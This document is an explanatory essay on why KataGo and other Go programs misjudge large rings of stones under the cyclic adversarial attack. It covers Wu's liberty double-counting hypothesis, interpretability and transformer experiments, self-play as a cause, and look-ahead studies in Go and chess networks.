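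In these experiments, images built to fool neural networks slightly biased people's forced choices. Nobody in the 2023 experiment mistook a vase for a cat, whereas a network may do so with great confidence. The experiments show that humans are not wholly immune to this kind of manipulation. They may understate human vulnerability, because the researchers had no copy of a human visual system to design the images against.

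### Performance and competence

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist who studies perception, offers a way to describe such failures in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion under whatever limits apply. For example, a speaker who loses track of a very long sentence because of limited memory still knows the grammar. Firestone argues that people readily make this allowance for other people but too seldom for machines, and he calls for "species-fair" comparisons in which humans and machines work under similar constraints.

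An image classifier shown an adversarial image often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that the picture looks like patterned static with a hint of armadillo. In an earlier study with Zhenglong Zhou, Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had given to such images, and they picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict. Some of the apparent difference between the machine and the people had come from giving them different tasks.

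For Go, the argument would be that KataGo has the concept of a capturing race but some limit prevents it from applying the concept to rings. The limit could plausibly come from the network's design, since it has a fixed number of layers, must evaluate a position in a single pass, and has no place to store which stones it has already counted. A person who had to judge a forty-stone race at a glance would make mistakes too.

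But relaxing a performance limit usually reduces the errors it causes. A person who misjudges a capturing race at a glance can take ten minutes and count the liberties. KataGo still usually lost to the adversary when extra visits gave it more time. The comparison is inexact because KataGo doesn't use the extra time to recount liberties, so a performance limit remains possible. It is at least as likely that the network learned a slightly wrong rule that happens to work on ordinary groups, which would be a fault in competence even if it rarely caused trouble.

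Firestone's distinction therefore supports the narrow-flaw view less than it first seems to, but the view does not depend on it. A person can have a false belief about one unusual kind of chess ending and still understand chess. The important question is then how much of the game the flaw affects.

### Unequal testing

Someone replied to Taran that nobody can query a copy of Magnus Carlsen. To give an opponent the same practice the adversary had, a professional would have to play ten games a day for about 270 years, learn nothing from them, and answer thousands of questions about what they would do next.

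A commenter in *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy* offers a thought experiment. A program plays a professional, then travels back in time to play the same person again, millions of times, while a weaker human expert studies the results. The commenter isn't sure what the expert would find, but suggests the professional might have a mistaken idea about some type of position and make the same oversight there every time.

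The objection in the same discussion is that people have long had strong incentives to find such tricks. Chess players prepare surprising lines for particular opponents, and choose weaker moves when they expect that opponent to answer badly. Yet no novice has learned a line that reliably beats a world champion. This is some evidence that no such trick exists, but people tend to look where other people would. Automated testing at software companies has exposed faults in old programs that generations of human reviewers had missed, and Go players likewise missed the ring attack for years.

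Researchers have also built opponents for people, in much simpler tasks. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network to imitate how people choose, trained an adversary against that network, and then set the adversary against real people. This method closely resembles the one used against KataGo. In one task, people chose repeatedly between two options, and the adversary decided when each would give a reward. Although it had to give both options the same number of rewards, it timed them so that people picked the option it favoured about 70% of the time. The task does not test expert skill, though, so the result does not settle what such an adversary could do to a grandmaster.

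A better objection is that KataGo keeps losing to the ring attack in the same way until somebody retrains it. A professional who lost to a trick like that would probably not fall for it twice, and other professionals would hear about it.

Part of this difference comes from memory rather than understanding. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, and a professional who forgot every game would also keep losing. A fair comparison would let both sides learn between games, or neither. The remaining difference is how much correction each side needs. A Go player who already understands capturing races can fix the mistake after one explanation, which only has to point out that a familiar rule applies. KataGo's developers had to put many ring positions into its training games, and its evaluation of them improved over months. This suggests that the network hadn't learned anything as general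 as the player's rule.

A commenter in the same discussion, who is around 3 dan, adds that large capturing races do occur between humans and that no player past the beginner stage would be confused by them as the programs are. If so, professionals may have exploitable weaknesses, but probably not in anything so basic. The argument from unequal testing removes one reason to think KataGo's case is unique, but it can't show that human experts have equally serious flaws, because nobody has measured those flaws.

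### What the view predicts

If the flaw is narrow, KataGo's catastrophic errors should cluster around large rings. Small errors elsewhere would be consistent with this view, since a superhuman program need not be perfect. Morse told Lantz that Shin sometimes points out moves that KataGo recommends wrongly, and that most of the program's remaining errors do very little damage. But Morse also believes, without offering a test, that many other exploitable patterns exist. He argues that the ring attack became famous because it is unusually easy for people to understand, and that other weaknesses may be harder to describe. A dozen unrelated ways to make KataGo lose a won game would count heavily against the narrow-flaw view, even if no human could carry them out.

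If the rest of KataGo's understanding is sound, training on examples of rings should also repair the flaw, and the improvement should carry over to rings of different shapes in other parts of the board. Morse says that people who try the well-known ring trick on today's KataGo will fail. The attack team had less success. Its defences stopped the original adversary, but newly trained ones still won. Those results would best fit the view that the flaw is narrow if the new adversaries relied on some remaining gap in the handling of rings, and if further training kept making such gaps rarer and harder to find.

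If the flaw is narrow, there should also be evidence that KataGo really does look ahead in other positions. Morse describes a game KataGo played against itself, in which he thought it had missed a clever tactical move some fifty moves later. The program's records showed that it had considered the move and played towards it as the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point. Yet Morse also thinks Shin was better than KataGo at pure reading in their match, and that KataGo's great advantage is in judging positions. If he is right, KataGo's look-ahead may be real but offer little protection where its judgement fails.

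On this view, other highly capable systems should also have rare lapses, in places that depend on their design and on what their training left out. These lapses need not resemble KataGo's, just as a bat's perceptual errors need not resemble a person's. Each system could be reliable in ordinary use and still lose to someone who had found its weak spot. Such a weakness would be consistent with real understanding but not harmless, because an attacker could keep using it until the developers noticed.

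## What the network may compute when it misjudges a ring of stones

On both views, KataGo handles ordinary groups well and large rings badly. The views differ on what the program learned in place of the concept of a liberty. The most detailed answer comes from David Wu, KataGo's creator, who thinks the network's method of counting liberties gives the right total for any group that branches like a tree, but counts some liberties several times when the group closes into a large loop.

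### Counting liberties one step at a time

KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer stores several numbers for every point of the board and computes them from the previous layer's numbers at that point and the eight points around it, so information moves one point per layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone that runs for dozens of steps. Because the layers do not share their settings, training has to produce each step separately instead of teaching the network one rule for every layer to repeat.

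The network has one shortcut, global pooling, which summarises some of these numbers over the whole board and makes the summary available at every point. But a board-wide summary cannot easily represent which liberties belong to which group, so the counting problem remains much as Wu describes it.

Wu proposes that some channels (the separate sets of numbers in each layer) carry running totals of liberties along the connected stones of a group. For example, a stone in the middle of a horizontal row might have one empty point to its north and enemy stones to its south. The network would add that one liberty to each total passing through the stone, so a 3 arriving from the east would continue west as a 4, and a 1 arriving from the west would continue east as a 2. Nothing would pass through the enemy stones. After enough layers, totals from every part of the group would have reached every stone.

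This is essentially the stone-by-stone rule that came up in the debate about natural abstractions. It differs from the definition of a liberty in a way that is easy to write down. Let E(s) be the set of empty points next to stone s, and e(s) the number of points in that set. The correct count for a group of stones s₁ to sₙ is

L = |E(s₁) ∪ E(s₂) ∪ … ∪ E(sₙ)|

The union contains each empty point once, however many stones touch it. Under the message-passing rule, the total that stone s passes to its neighbour t is

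M(s→t) = e(s) + Σ M(u→s)

where the sum covers every neighbour u of s in the same group except t. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own e(s) plus all the totals it receives. The formula leaves out the deduction for empty points that touch the group in more than one place, which a few layers can handle where the stones involved are close together.

In a branching group, the totals start at the tips of the branches, and each liberty reaches each stone by only one route. A ring has no tips, and following the definition once around a ring with T liberties gives M = T + M, which no finite number satisfies unless T is zero. A real network has a limited number of layers, so it stops at a finite total, but that total depends on the number of steps as well as on the position.

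To count correctly, the network would have to attach more information to each total, such as where its liberties came from or which part of the ring the total already covers. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn. Training rewards it only in games where a large ring is at risk, which he estimates are under 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years.

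A few layers are enough to recognise a small loop as a whole, such as a solid block of four stones or the ring of stones around a single-point eye. Small loops are also common in the training games, and the network has to recognise eyes anyway. Wu's hypothesis therefore predicts errors only on loops too large for a few layers to recognise as a whole.

Wu is more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce examples is the main reason for the error, even if he has some of the details wrong. He does not claim to have observed the network double-counting.

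### A toy example

This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a measurement of KataGo. A ring of 16 stones runs around the edge of a 5-by-5 square. It has four liberties, one outside the middle of each side, so each liberty touches one stone. The example leaves out the fight with the enemy stones inside.

A corner stone has no liberty of its own. At each step, the total reaching it from each direction includes one more stone. After 15 steps, each total covers all the other stones in the ring and comes to 4 liberties. Adding the two totals at the corner stone gives 8, twice the true number.

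If an enemy stone replaces the stone at the opposite corner, the other 15 stones still form one group, now an open chain with the same four liberties. The totals from each direction begin at the gap, so each direction contributes 2. The sum is 4 and stays there however many more steps the network takes.

| Steps taken | Corner stone's count, closed ring | Corner stone's count, open chain | True number of liberties |
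|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 31 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The liberty count for the closed ring is temporarily correct, between steps 6 and 9. But a network that always stopped at step 8 would miscount the open chain. The ends of that chain are 14 steps apart, so after 8 steps the network would have counted only two of the four liberties. No fixed number of steps works for both shapes, and open chains are far more common in training.

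An error of this size can easily decide a capturing race. Suppose the ring is racing against a group with six liberties, and the ring's owner is to move. The ring loses if it has four liberties, but with eight it would win even if its owner played elsewhere, as KataGo tends to do.

### Breaking the ring

Taran took KataGo's success on simpler problems with interior liberties as a sign that Wu's explanation was incomplete. Wu replied that this success supports his explanation, because those problems contain no large loop.

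Wu's edited positions provide a more direct comparison. Opening the ring in them removed the error. Wu used a crosscut to open the ring without freeing the inner group. In a crosscut, two stones of each colour face each other diagonally, so neither pair connects along the lines of the board. The toy example also uses a crosscut, at the opposite corner. Wu also found that it made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

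Wang and colleagues built similar pairs of positions with smaller edits. In one pair, taken from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the liberty counts, the life-and-death status of the groups or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

These edits establish that the loop triggers the error. They are weaker evidence that the network is miscounting liberties, because a loop can also affect a group's safety in another way. An eye is false when the stones around it are not properly connected, so that the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring, those stones may be connected the long way round, which makes the eye real. Some of the examples Wu later wrote by hand for KataGo's training contain such eyes. A ring can therefore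 be alive where the same stones in an open chain would be dead. A network that had learned to treat loops as safer, but overestimated how much safer they are, would also stop making the error once someone broke the ring.

The two explanations predict different responses to extra liberties. If KataGo counts the ring's liberties twice, its estimate should become correct once the enemy group has more than twice as many liberties as the ring. If it gives every loop a general safety bonus, the exact liberty counts should matter much less. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

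KataGo can also misjudge a ring with one stone missing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network treats such a group as a closed ring. That would be sensible in normal play, since strong players treat two stones as connected when the opponent cannot separate them. Wu's hypothesis is consistent with this if the totals pass between stones that are connected in practice, but the network would then also have to judge which gaps the opponent can exploit.

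### Inside the network

To find where the error arises, the same researchers compared the activations, or numbers, that each layer produces when KataGo evaluates a board without search. They used three pairs of positions: one built by hand, one from a game between a human and KataGo, and one adapted from one of the adversary's games. In each pair, one board had a closed ring and the other an open one. They also compared nine successive versions of KataGo, the last two of which had trained on ring positions.

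On a board with a closed ring, the nine versions produced similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the newest version gradually diverged from the one the adversary had beaten, and the difference became pronounced from about layer 21. Training on rings had apparently changed mainly the later stages of the computation. This fits Wu's hypothesis, since totals need many layers to travel around a large ring. It is not strong support, because any judgement that combines information from distant parts of the board would also form late.

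At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed sharply between the older and the newest network on the same board. They also differed when the older network evaluated a closed ring and then an open one. The contrast was fainter where the ring was safe anyway, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the group there did not depend on "the illusion created by the cycle". As a control, they made a similar edit to a position whose ring was already broken. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they were not reacting to just any change on the board.

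The researchers warn that these channels may not be the root cause, because the networks begin to diverge several layers earlier. They also analyzed only a handful of positions and did not test whether altering the channels would change KataGo's evaluation. If replacing those activations with their values from the open ring corrected the evaluation, that would show that the channels carry the error forward, but not where it began.

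The pattern in the channels also doesn't quite match a liberty count. The channels differ across the entire board, whereas a count for one group should be concentrated on that group's stones. Their sign also depends on whose turn it is. This looks more like an estimate of who is winning. If so, the researchers may have found where the result of KataGo's mistake appears, several steps after the mistake.

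In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network said that a group in a Redwood Research training programme had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but "didn't get very far". The same researcher thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. No later study appears to have traced the error to a particular computation, so Wu's account remains a hypothesis.

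### The same error in other programs

The cyclic adversary occasionally beat other programs, which should not share the error if it came from an accident of KataGo's training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 simulations. Wang and colleagues found that at these settings both programs win most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits.

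The adversary's search still modeled its opponents as KataGo, so it kept mispredicting their moves. Even so, its results were far from negligible. A member of the attack team pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would belong in the top 250.

The low rates are a poor measure of how badly the other programs misjudge rings, since those programs made very large errors on Wu's test positions. Wu expects an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to win consistently. A video of test positions shows the Chinese programs Golaxy and FineArt making similar misjudgements, but this does not prove that an attacker could reach such positions from an empty board.

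These programs learned separately, so bad luck in one training run cannot explain the error. But the open-source ones, and probably the others, combine a convolutional network with self-play, so comparing them cannot show which of the two causes the error. To separate the two, researchers had to change the network while keeping the training method.

### Larger kernels and a transformer

The attack team first tried a small change, training networks with larger kernels. A convolution's kernel is the patch of points it processes at each step, so a larger kernel lets information travel further per layer. These networks did not handle rings any better.

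This counts only slightly against the convolution account. A larger kernel reduces the number of steps around a ring, but the totals can still go around it. The network may also still use local methods when wider ones are available. And the team trained these networks on old KataGo games instead of new self-play games, and KataGo had not learned about rings from those same old games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, made a larger change by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images. Theirs divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. Each layer can combine information from any two patches directly, so information no longer has to cross the board one point at a time. The network computes from the position how much each patch should influence the others.

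The network had 16 layers and kept KataGo's inputs and output layers. The researchers trained it by self-play, using only games played by their own transformers, starting with 4 layers and moving to 8 and then 16. Training took 563 GPU-days. The program trained more slowly than a convolutional one and was weaker for the same amount of search, so its strength needs checking before its losses can count as those of a superhuman program.

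The researchers estimated the program's rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3,974 with 65,536, based on comparisons with KataGo. The highest rating any human had reached on the same scale was 3,877. The estimates involve the same kind of extrapolation as KataGo's own ratings, but games against people roughly support them. A version using 65,536 visits ranked ninth on the Go server KGS. The project's page *Vision transformer* also reports three games against professionals. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points, lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, and then beat Li by 4 points in a rematch. Three games is a small sample, and the search ran on 64 parallel threads, which weakens play somewhat. It is safer to describe the program as about as strong as a top professional than as far beyond any human.

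The transformer also misjudged rings. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, it won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. In these games the adversary tended to fill the board densely and keep its group inside the ring small. Pelrine beat the version of the transformer that had played the professionals by hand, also at 65,536 visits. This was the easiest of the attacks he reproduced for the study.

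The most informative test is a single position on an 11-by-11 board. Black is winning, but the transformer with 512 visits estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average over ten trials. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. This is Wu's edit, and it has the same effect on a network without convolutional layers in its main body. More search corrected the error on this small board, since the transformer with 2,048 visits evaluated the closed ring correctly too.

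### What remains of the convolution account

The page *Vision transformer* concludes that the experiment "rules out CNN backbones as the root cause" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). The experiment supports this claim well if it means that the error can occur without convolution, but does not show that convolution plays no part in KataGo's own failure. Two networks can make the same error through different computations, and nobody has established how either of these networks produces it.

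Before the transformer result, Wu had said he had "genuinely no idea" whether a transformer would do better. He thought it was easier to see why a convolutional network would make this mistake, but did not take that as a reason to expect other designs to avoid it. The result counts against the claim that convolution fully explains the mistake, but that claim is stronger than the one Wu made.

A transformer could plausibly learn a similar shortcut. It can compare two distant points in one layer, but that does not tell it whether the stones there belong to the same group, because an enemy stone at any link can break the chain between them. The network has to work out which stones are connected before it can count their liberties, and with 16 layers it may do so by extending local connections step by step. That method could go wrong on loops for much the same reason as Wu's. This is speculation,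 since nobody has published an analysis of the transformer's internal activations on rings.

Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few extra layers would help the network handle rings correctly, but they leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer or some other design would. Their adversary beat the network on boards as small as 13 by 13, and KataGo itself is vulnerable from about 12 by 12. If the network were simply too shallow to take in a large ring, it should do noticeably better on small boards, where distances are shorter.

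Convolution seems to make the problem somewhat worse without being its only source. The researchers also trained a small convolutional program with much the same training settings. It became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which they take to suggest that transformers may be marginally more robust. It also lost heavily to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploits is not unique to transformers. Another team built a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, it did better on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still made errors.

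### Why self-play leaves the error in place

All the networks in these experiments learned from games between Go programs, and few of those games contained large rings. Wu's estimate of how rare rings are therefore applies to the transformer as well as to KataGo, and it is the part of his explanation that the transformer experiment does not undermine. Later changes to KataGo's training also support it. KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions with rings, and within two months the network's judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically.

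A small convolutional network can learn a good deal about rings if it sees enough of them. The adversary's network has far fewer layers than KataGo's, yet it predicts the results of their games more steadily than KataGo does. This may be partly because it has learned how KataGo will respond, and Wang and colleagues note that the adversary may misjudge some rings itself. Still, its success makes it unlikely that convolutional networks simply cannot represent the danger to a ring.

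Self-play can also make the few available examples misleading. Suppose one copy of a program forms a large ring and wrongly evaluates it as safe. Its opponent, a copy of the same program, makes the same error, so it has no reason to use moves to surround the ring and will probably play elsewhere. The ring survives, its owner may well win, and training then adjusts the network to predict a win from such positions. The result is accurate for those two players, but the network learns nothing from it about what an opponent could have done by attacking the ring.

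Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves the same way may explore too little and settle into habits that neither side challenges. They found that the transformer became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering as it grew stronger, so the additional games it played apparently did not expose the error.

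Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But they require a player to find the best reply to the strategies played so far, including any reply that exploits a rare mistake. A Go program samples a tiny fraction of the possible games and improves by small adjustments, so it can miss the reply that would expose the mistake. In the discussion with Wu, a member of the attack team said that some multi-agent researchers consider this failure of simple self-play textbook material.

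The transformer's loss to Ryan Li is an independent example. Li chose the Flying Dagger, an opening sequence that had troubled earlier Go programs, and gained an early advantage when the transformer misplayed it. KataGo's developers had corrected the same weakness by adding positions from the sequence to the training games, and 14% of KataGo's self-play games now begin from special positions of various kinds. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions, and their transformer developed the same weakness.

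The Flying Dagger has nothing to do with rings. It is a difficult opening, even for strong humans, and a much less basic problem than counting liberties. In both cases, though, a program can become very strong through self-play without properly learning a rare line of play, and an opponent can then choose that line. Every network the researchers tested learned from self-play games, so the experiments do not show how much of the ring error comes from misleading results and how much from a lack of examples.

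The causes also reinforce each other. If the correct count is hard to learn, the network needs more examples than usual, but self-play supplies fewer. This leaves a more general version of Wu's explanation, in which the network learned a method that was easy to compute and nearly always right, and its training games included too few counterexamples to make it replace that method. Message passing in convolutional layers plausibly describes how this happened in KataGo, but the transformer shows that the same failure can occur without convolutional layers.

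### What a nearly correct rule would mean

If KataGo counts liberties roughly as Wu proposes, the strong version of the pattern-matching view is wrong about liberties. A program that only associated familiar arrangements of stones with results would not pass running totals along a group. Wu's rule works by calculation, so it can handle branching groups of any shape, including shapes that never appeared in training. Its failures also follow from the calculation rather than being scattered across unfamiliar positions.

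The moderate version, which credits the programs with approximations to the real concepts, fits the hypothesis closely. Wu's rule also does nothing to ensure that each liberty is counted only once, which is basic to counting. On an open chain, each distant liberty is counted once only because information about it can arrive by just one route. If Wu is right, KataGo's network misjudges a ring because it correctly follows a wrong rule, whereas a person who counts a guest at a round table twice has slipped while trying to follow the right rule and will accept the correction.

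Supporters of the narrow-flaw view can accept all of this and still argue that the defect is narrow, because the rule fails under one simple condition, when the group contains a large loop. People also rely on shortcuts whose assumptions they rarely check. For example, they add up the liberties in separate areas, which gives the right total only if the areas do not overlap. On this reading, KataGo has a working concept of a liberty with one faulty step. Several independently trained programs also fail in the same place, which suggests that rings are unusually difficult, rather than one of many random gaps that differ between programs.

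The searches were not independent, which weakens that last argument. The adversary that beat the transformer started from one that already specialised in rings, so it was likely to find a ring attack whatever other flaws the transformer had. The explanation based on simple rules and scarce examples could also apply beyond liberties, to any concept for which an easy approximation is right in almost every training game. We can't tell from the ring error alone how many such concepts Go contains.

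Double counting around a ring also cannot explain the adversary's early wins, in which it trapped large groups that mostly had ordinary shapes. KataGo therefore misjudges liberties in some positions without rings too, although its search almost always made up for the error in those positions.

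## Whether the programs look ahead, and why looking ahead misses the capture

KataGo's search makes up for many of its network's errors, but usually not those about rings. Anyone who holds the narrow-flaw view has to explain why, because on that view the programs really do look ahead everywhere else.

A Go program could look ahead in its search or in its network. The search looks ahead explicitly, by playing out moves on a simulated board. The network might also look ahead internally, by working out future moves to evaluate the present position. This is plausible because the policy output is trained to imitate the moves that a search selected, and one way to predict the result of a search is to carry out a small one. Researchers cannot tell from good moves alone whether a network does this, since a rule of thumb could produce the same moves. They have to examine the activations, and they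 have done so for a Go program and a chess program related to KataGo.

### How Leela Zero judges ladders

A ladder is a chase across the board. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender adds a stone and has two, and the attacker takes one away again. The stones form a diagonal staircase to the edge, where the defender runs out of room and loses the group. If the defender already has another stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, the group can connect to it and escape. The attacker therefore needs to check for distant breakers before starting a ladder.

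Beginners learn to read ladders early, but programs have struggled with them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders.

Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero's network judges ladders without any search. She built 50 pairs of boards showing the start of a ladder, with a breaker on only one board in each pair. The policy output gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network therefore takes account of a distant stone that will matter only many moves later.

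Du used activation patching to find where it does so. She ran the network on the board without the breaker while replacing some of its activations with those from the board with the breaker. Replacing a single channel (number 118 of 256) in the first five of the network's 40 layers produced 79.9% of the full effect of a breaker. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

Information in Leela Zero's network travels at most two points per layer, so on one of Du's boards it needed at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder. The network's judgement appeared almost as soon as the information could arrive. A ladder that runs seven or eight points diagonally takes about thirty moves to play out, so the network probably didn't work through them one by one. More likely, it used a shortcut, such as checking whether the defender has a stone along the diagonal. Channel 118 hardly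 changed when Du moved a stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, so it apparently registers the breaker, while other parts of the network recognise the ladder.

Du examined ladders running in one direction, with the simplest kind of breaker and only two starting lengths. She chose those lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. She suggests that long ladders are rare in the training games because players almost never play a ladder out. Someone who understands ladders can follow a long one as well as a short one. The network's weakness resembles the ring error, because in both cases it learned something that works at common sizes and becomes unreliable at rare ones.

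### What KataGo gets from its programmers

Du chose Leela Zero partly because KataGo's network doesn't have to work out ladders for itself. Conventional code calculates which stones a ladder can capture and passes the answer to the network as an input. KataGo's good play in ladders is therefore no evidence that its network can look ahead, and the network may have no counterpart to Du's channel. Cohen complains that Go programs have no bridge from logic to intuition. This input gives KataGo one for ladders, although a programmer had to build it.

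A network can misjudge a ring even when it is given the literal number of liberties, which Du says is among KataGo's hand-made inputs. In comments under Du's study, Wu explains that strong players, and probably strong networks, rely on how many moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent must first protect the stone that will fill one of them. The network has to estimate this number itself and can get it wrong.

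Wu also mentions positions in which Leela Zero could not detect that a large group was down to its last liberty, even though no special input could be blamed for the error. He concludes that the networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that almost always work, instead of a correct general method. Du had expected Go to favour general methods more than chess does, because its board is larger and all its pieces are alike. Wu's examples suggest that, at least for liberties, the network can play very well without a general method.

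### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence of look-ahead inside a network comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, which combines a policy output, a value output and a tree search much as the Go programs do. The researchers studied the network with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could test what it stored at a particular square.

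The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of the network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of the remaining puzzles, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook move before it chooses the knight move.

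For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with one small change that altered the full network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the second board into the first, one square at a time. Patching the square where the rook would land lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average at layer 10, enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

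They also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the rook's landing square back to the knight's. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's activations, the landing square of the player's second move, which is the rook move in the example. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same classifier on an untrained network.

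The patching and cutting experiments show that the information the classifier found affects the network's choice of move, which the classifier alone could not show. The result applies to a narrow set of positions, because Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of the puzzles, chosen because simple rules were unlikely to solve them. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. They did not identify the exact algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines of play.

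In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions to test whether the network considers several lines. Disturbing the square of a later move in one solution often made the network favour the first move of the other, as expected if it compares them. Cruz also found faint traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh move counting both players' moves. The network's behaviour varied considerably with the type of position.

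A sceptic could say that the network recognises a familiar mating pattern that includes the rook's landing square, so the square would matter even if the network did not work through the moves in between. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A full description of the algorithm might settle the question. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) works towards such a description by replacing parts of a chess network with sparser components that are easier to interpret.

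### Correct solutions that the network discards

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of the same chess network into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. In nearly half of these puzzles, the solution ended in checkmate.

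The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead. The network went wrong in its last layers, which increasingly favoured safe play, while 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. They tested this on one network and do not know exactly how it implements the preference.

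This result complicates both views of the Go programs. A network can look ahead and still play a bad move, so KataGo's errors on rings do not prove that it never computes the danger, and evidence of look-ahead does not guarantee sensible play. Nobody appears to have tested whether KataGo's intermediate layers evaluate rings correctly before later layers override them. The comparison that picked out a few channels at layer 26 did not test this.

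The chess puzzles also differ from rings because the network's value output can help the search correct a wrong move. In 97% of the discarded solutions, that output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full program recovered such solutions when it searched enough. On rings, Wu found that KataGo's move suggestions and its value output are both wrong.

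### What one network can show about another

A finding in Leela Chess Zero shows that this kind of training can produce look-ahead inside a network, but KataGo may not have it. The two programs play different games, and KataGo's network is convolutional while the chess network is a transformer. Separately trained Go programs make the same errors on rings, which shows that they can arrive at similar solutions. That is a reason to test for a shared mechanism, but it doesn't establish that one exists.

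The chess results weaken the strong version of the pattern-matching view, which says that the networks contain only associations between positions and results. They give less support to the narrow-flaw view, because no one has shown comparable look-ahead in a network that misjudges rings. Even if KataGo's network looked as far ahead as the chess network does, the adversary needs more moves than that to surround a ring, so KataGo would need its search to look that far ahead.

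### Why the search does not find the capture

The search has to simulate the opponent's attack to recognise the danger in time. The policy output gives the attacking moves little weight, since filling the liberties of a safe group would waste a turn. If the search tries one anyway, the value output still rates the ring as safe. Nothing then leads the search to continue the attack, and its estimate of the position stays high.

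A small example shows how these errors work together. Suppose KataGo is Black and the search is choosing a reply for White. On White's turn it selects the move with the lowest value of

V(c) − α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

White has an ordinary move with a policy probability of 0.9 and an attacking move with a policy probability of 0.001. The value output gives Black a 0.98 chance of winning after the ordinary move and a 0.99 chance after the attack. We set α to 1, ignore White's other moves and assume that the estimates do not change.

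After 10,000 simulations, √N is 100 and almost all the visits have gone to the ordinary move. The ordinary move's score is about 0.98 − 0.9 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.971. The attack's score after n visits is 0.99 − 0.1 / (1 + n), which is below 0.971 only while n is 4 or less. The search therefore tries the attack five times. Each visit returns an estimate of 0.99, and five visits are too few for the search to reach a second attacking move.

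The table compares this with two cases in which one of the outputs is better. In the middle row, both White moves have a probability of 0.45. The last row assumes that the search values the attack at 0.99 until trying it once.

| Policy probability of the attack | Black's estimated chance after the attack | Visits to the attack out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 0.99 | about 2,800 |
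| 0.001 | 0.05 | about 8,700 |

On rings, the policy and value outputs both fail, so neither corrects the other. If the policy output gave the attacking moves enough probability, the search would follow them often enough to reach the capture, even with a bad value output. If the value output reflected the danger, a single visit to an attacking move would lead the search to spend nearly all its later visits there, and Black's average estimate would fall to about 0.17. The discarded chess solutions resemble this second case.

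More search helps only slowly. Once N is large, the number of visits to the attack approaches

n ≈ α · P / Δ · √N

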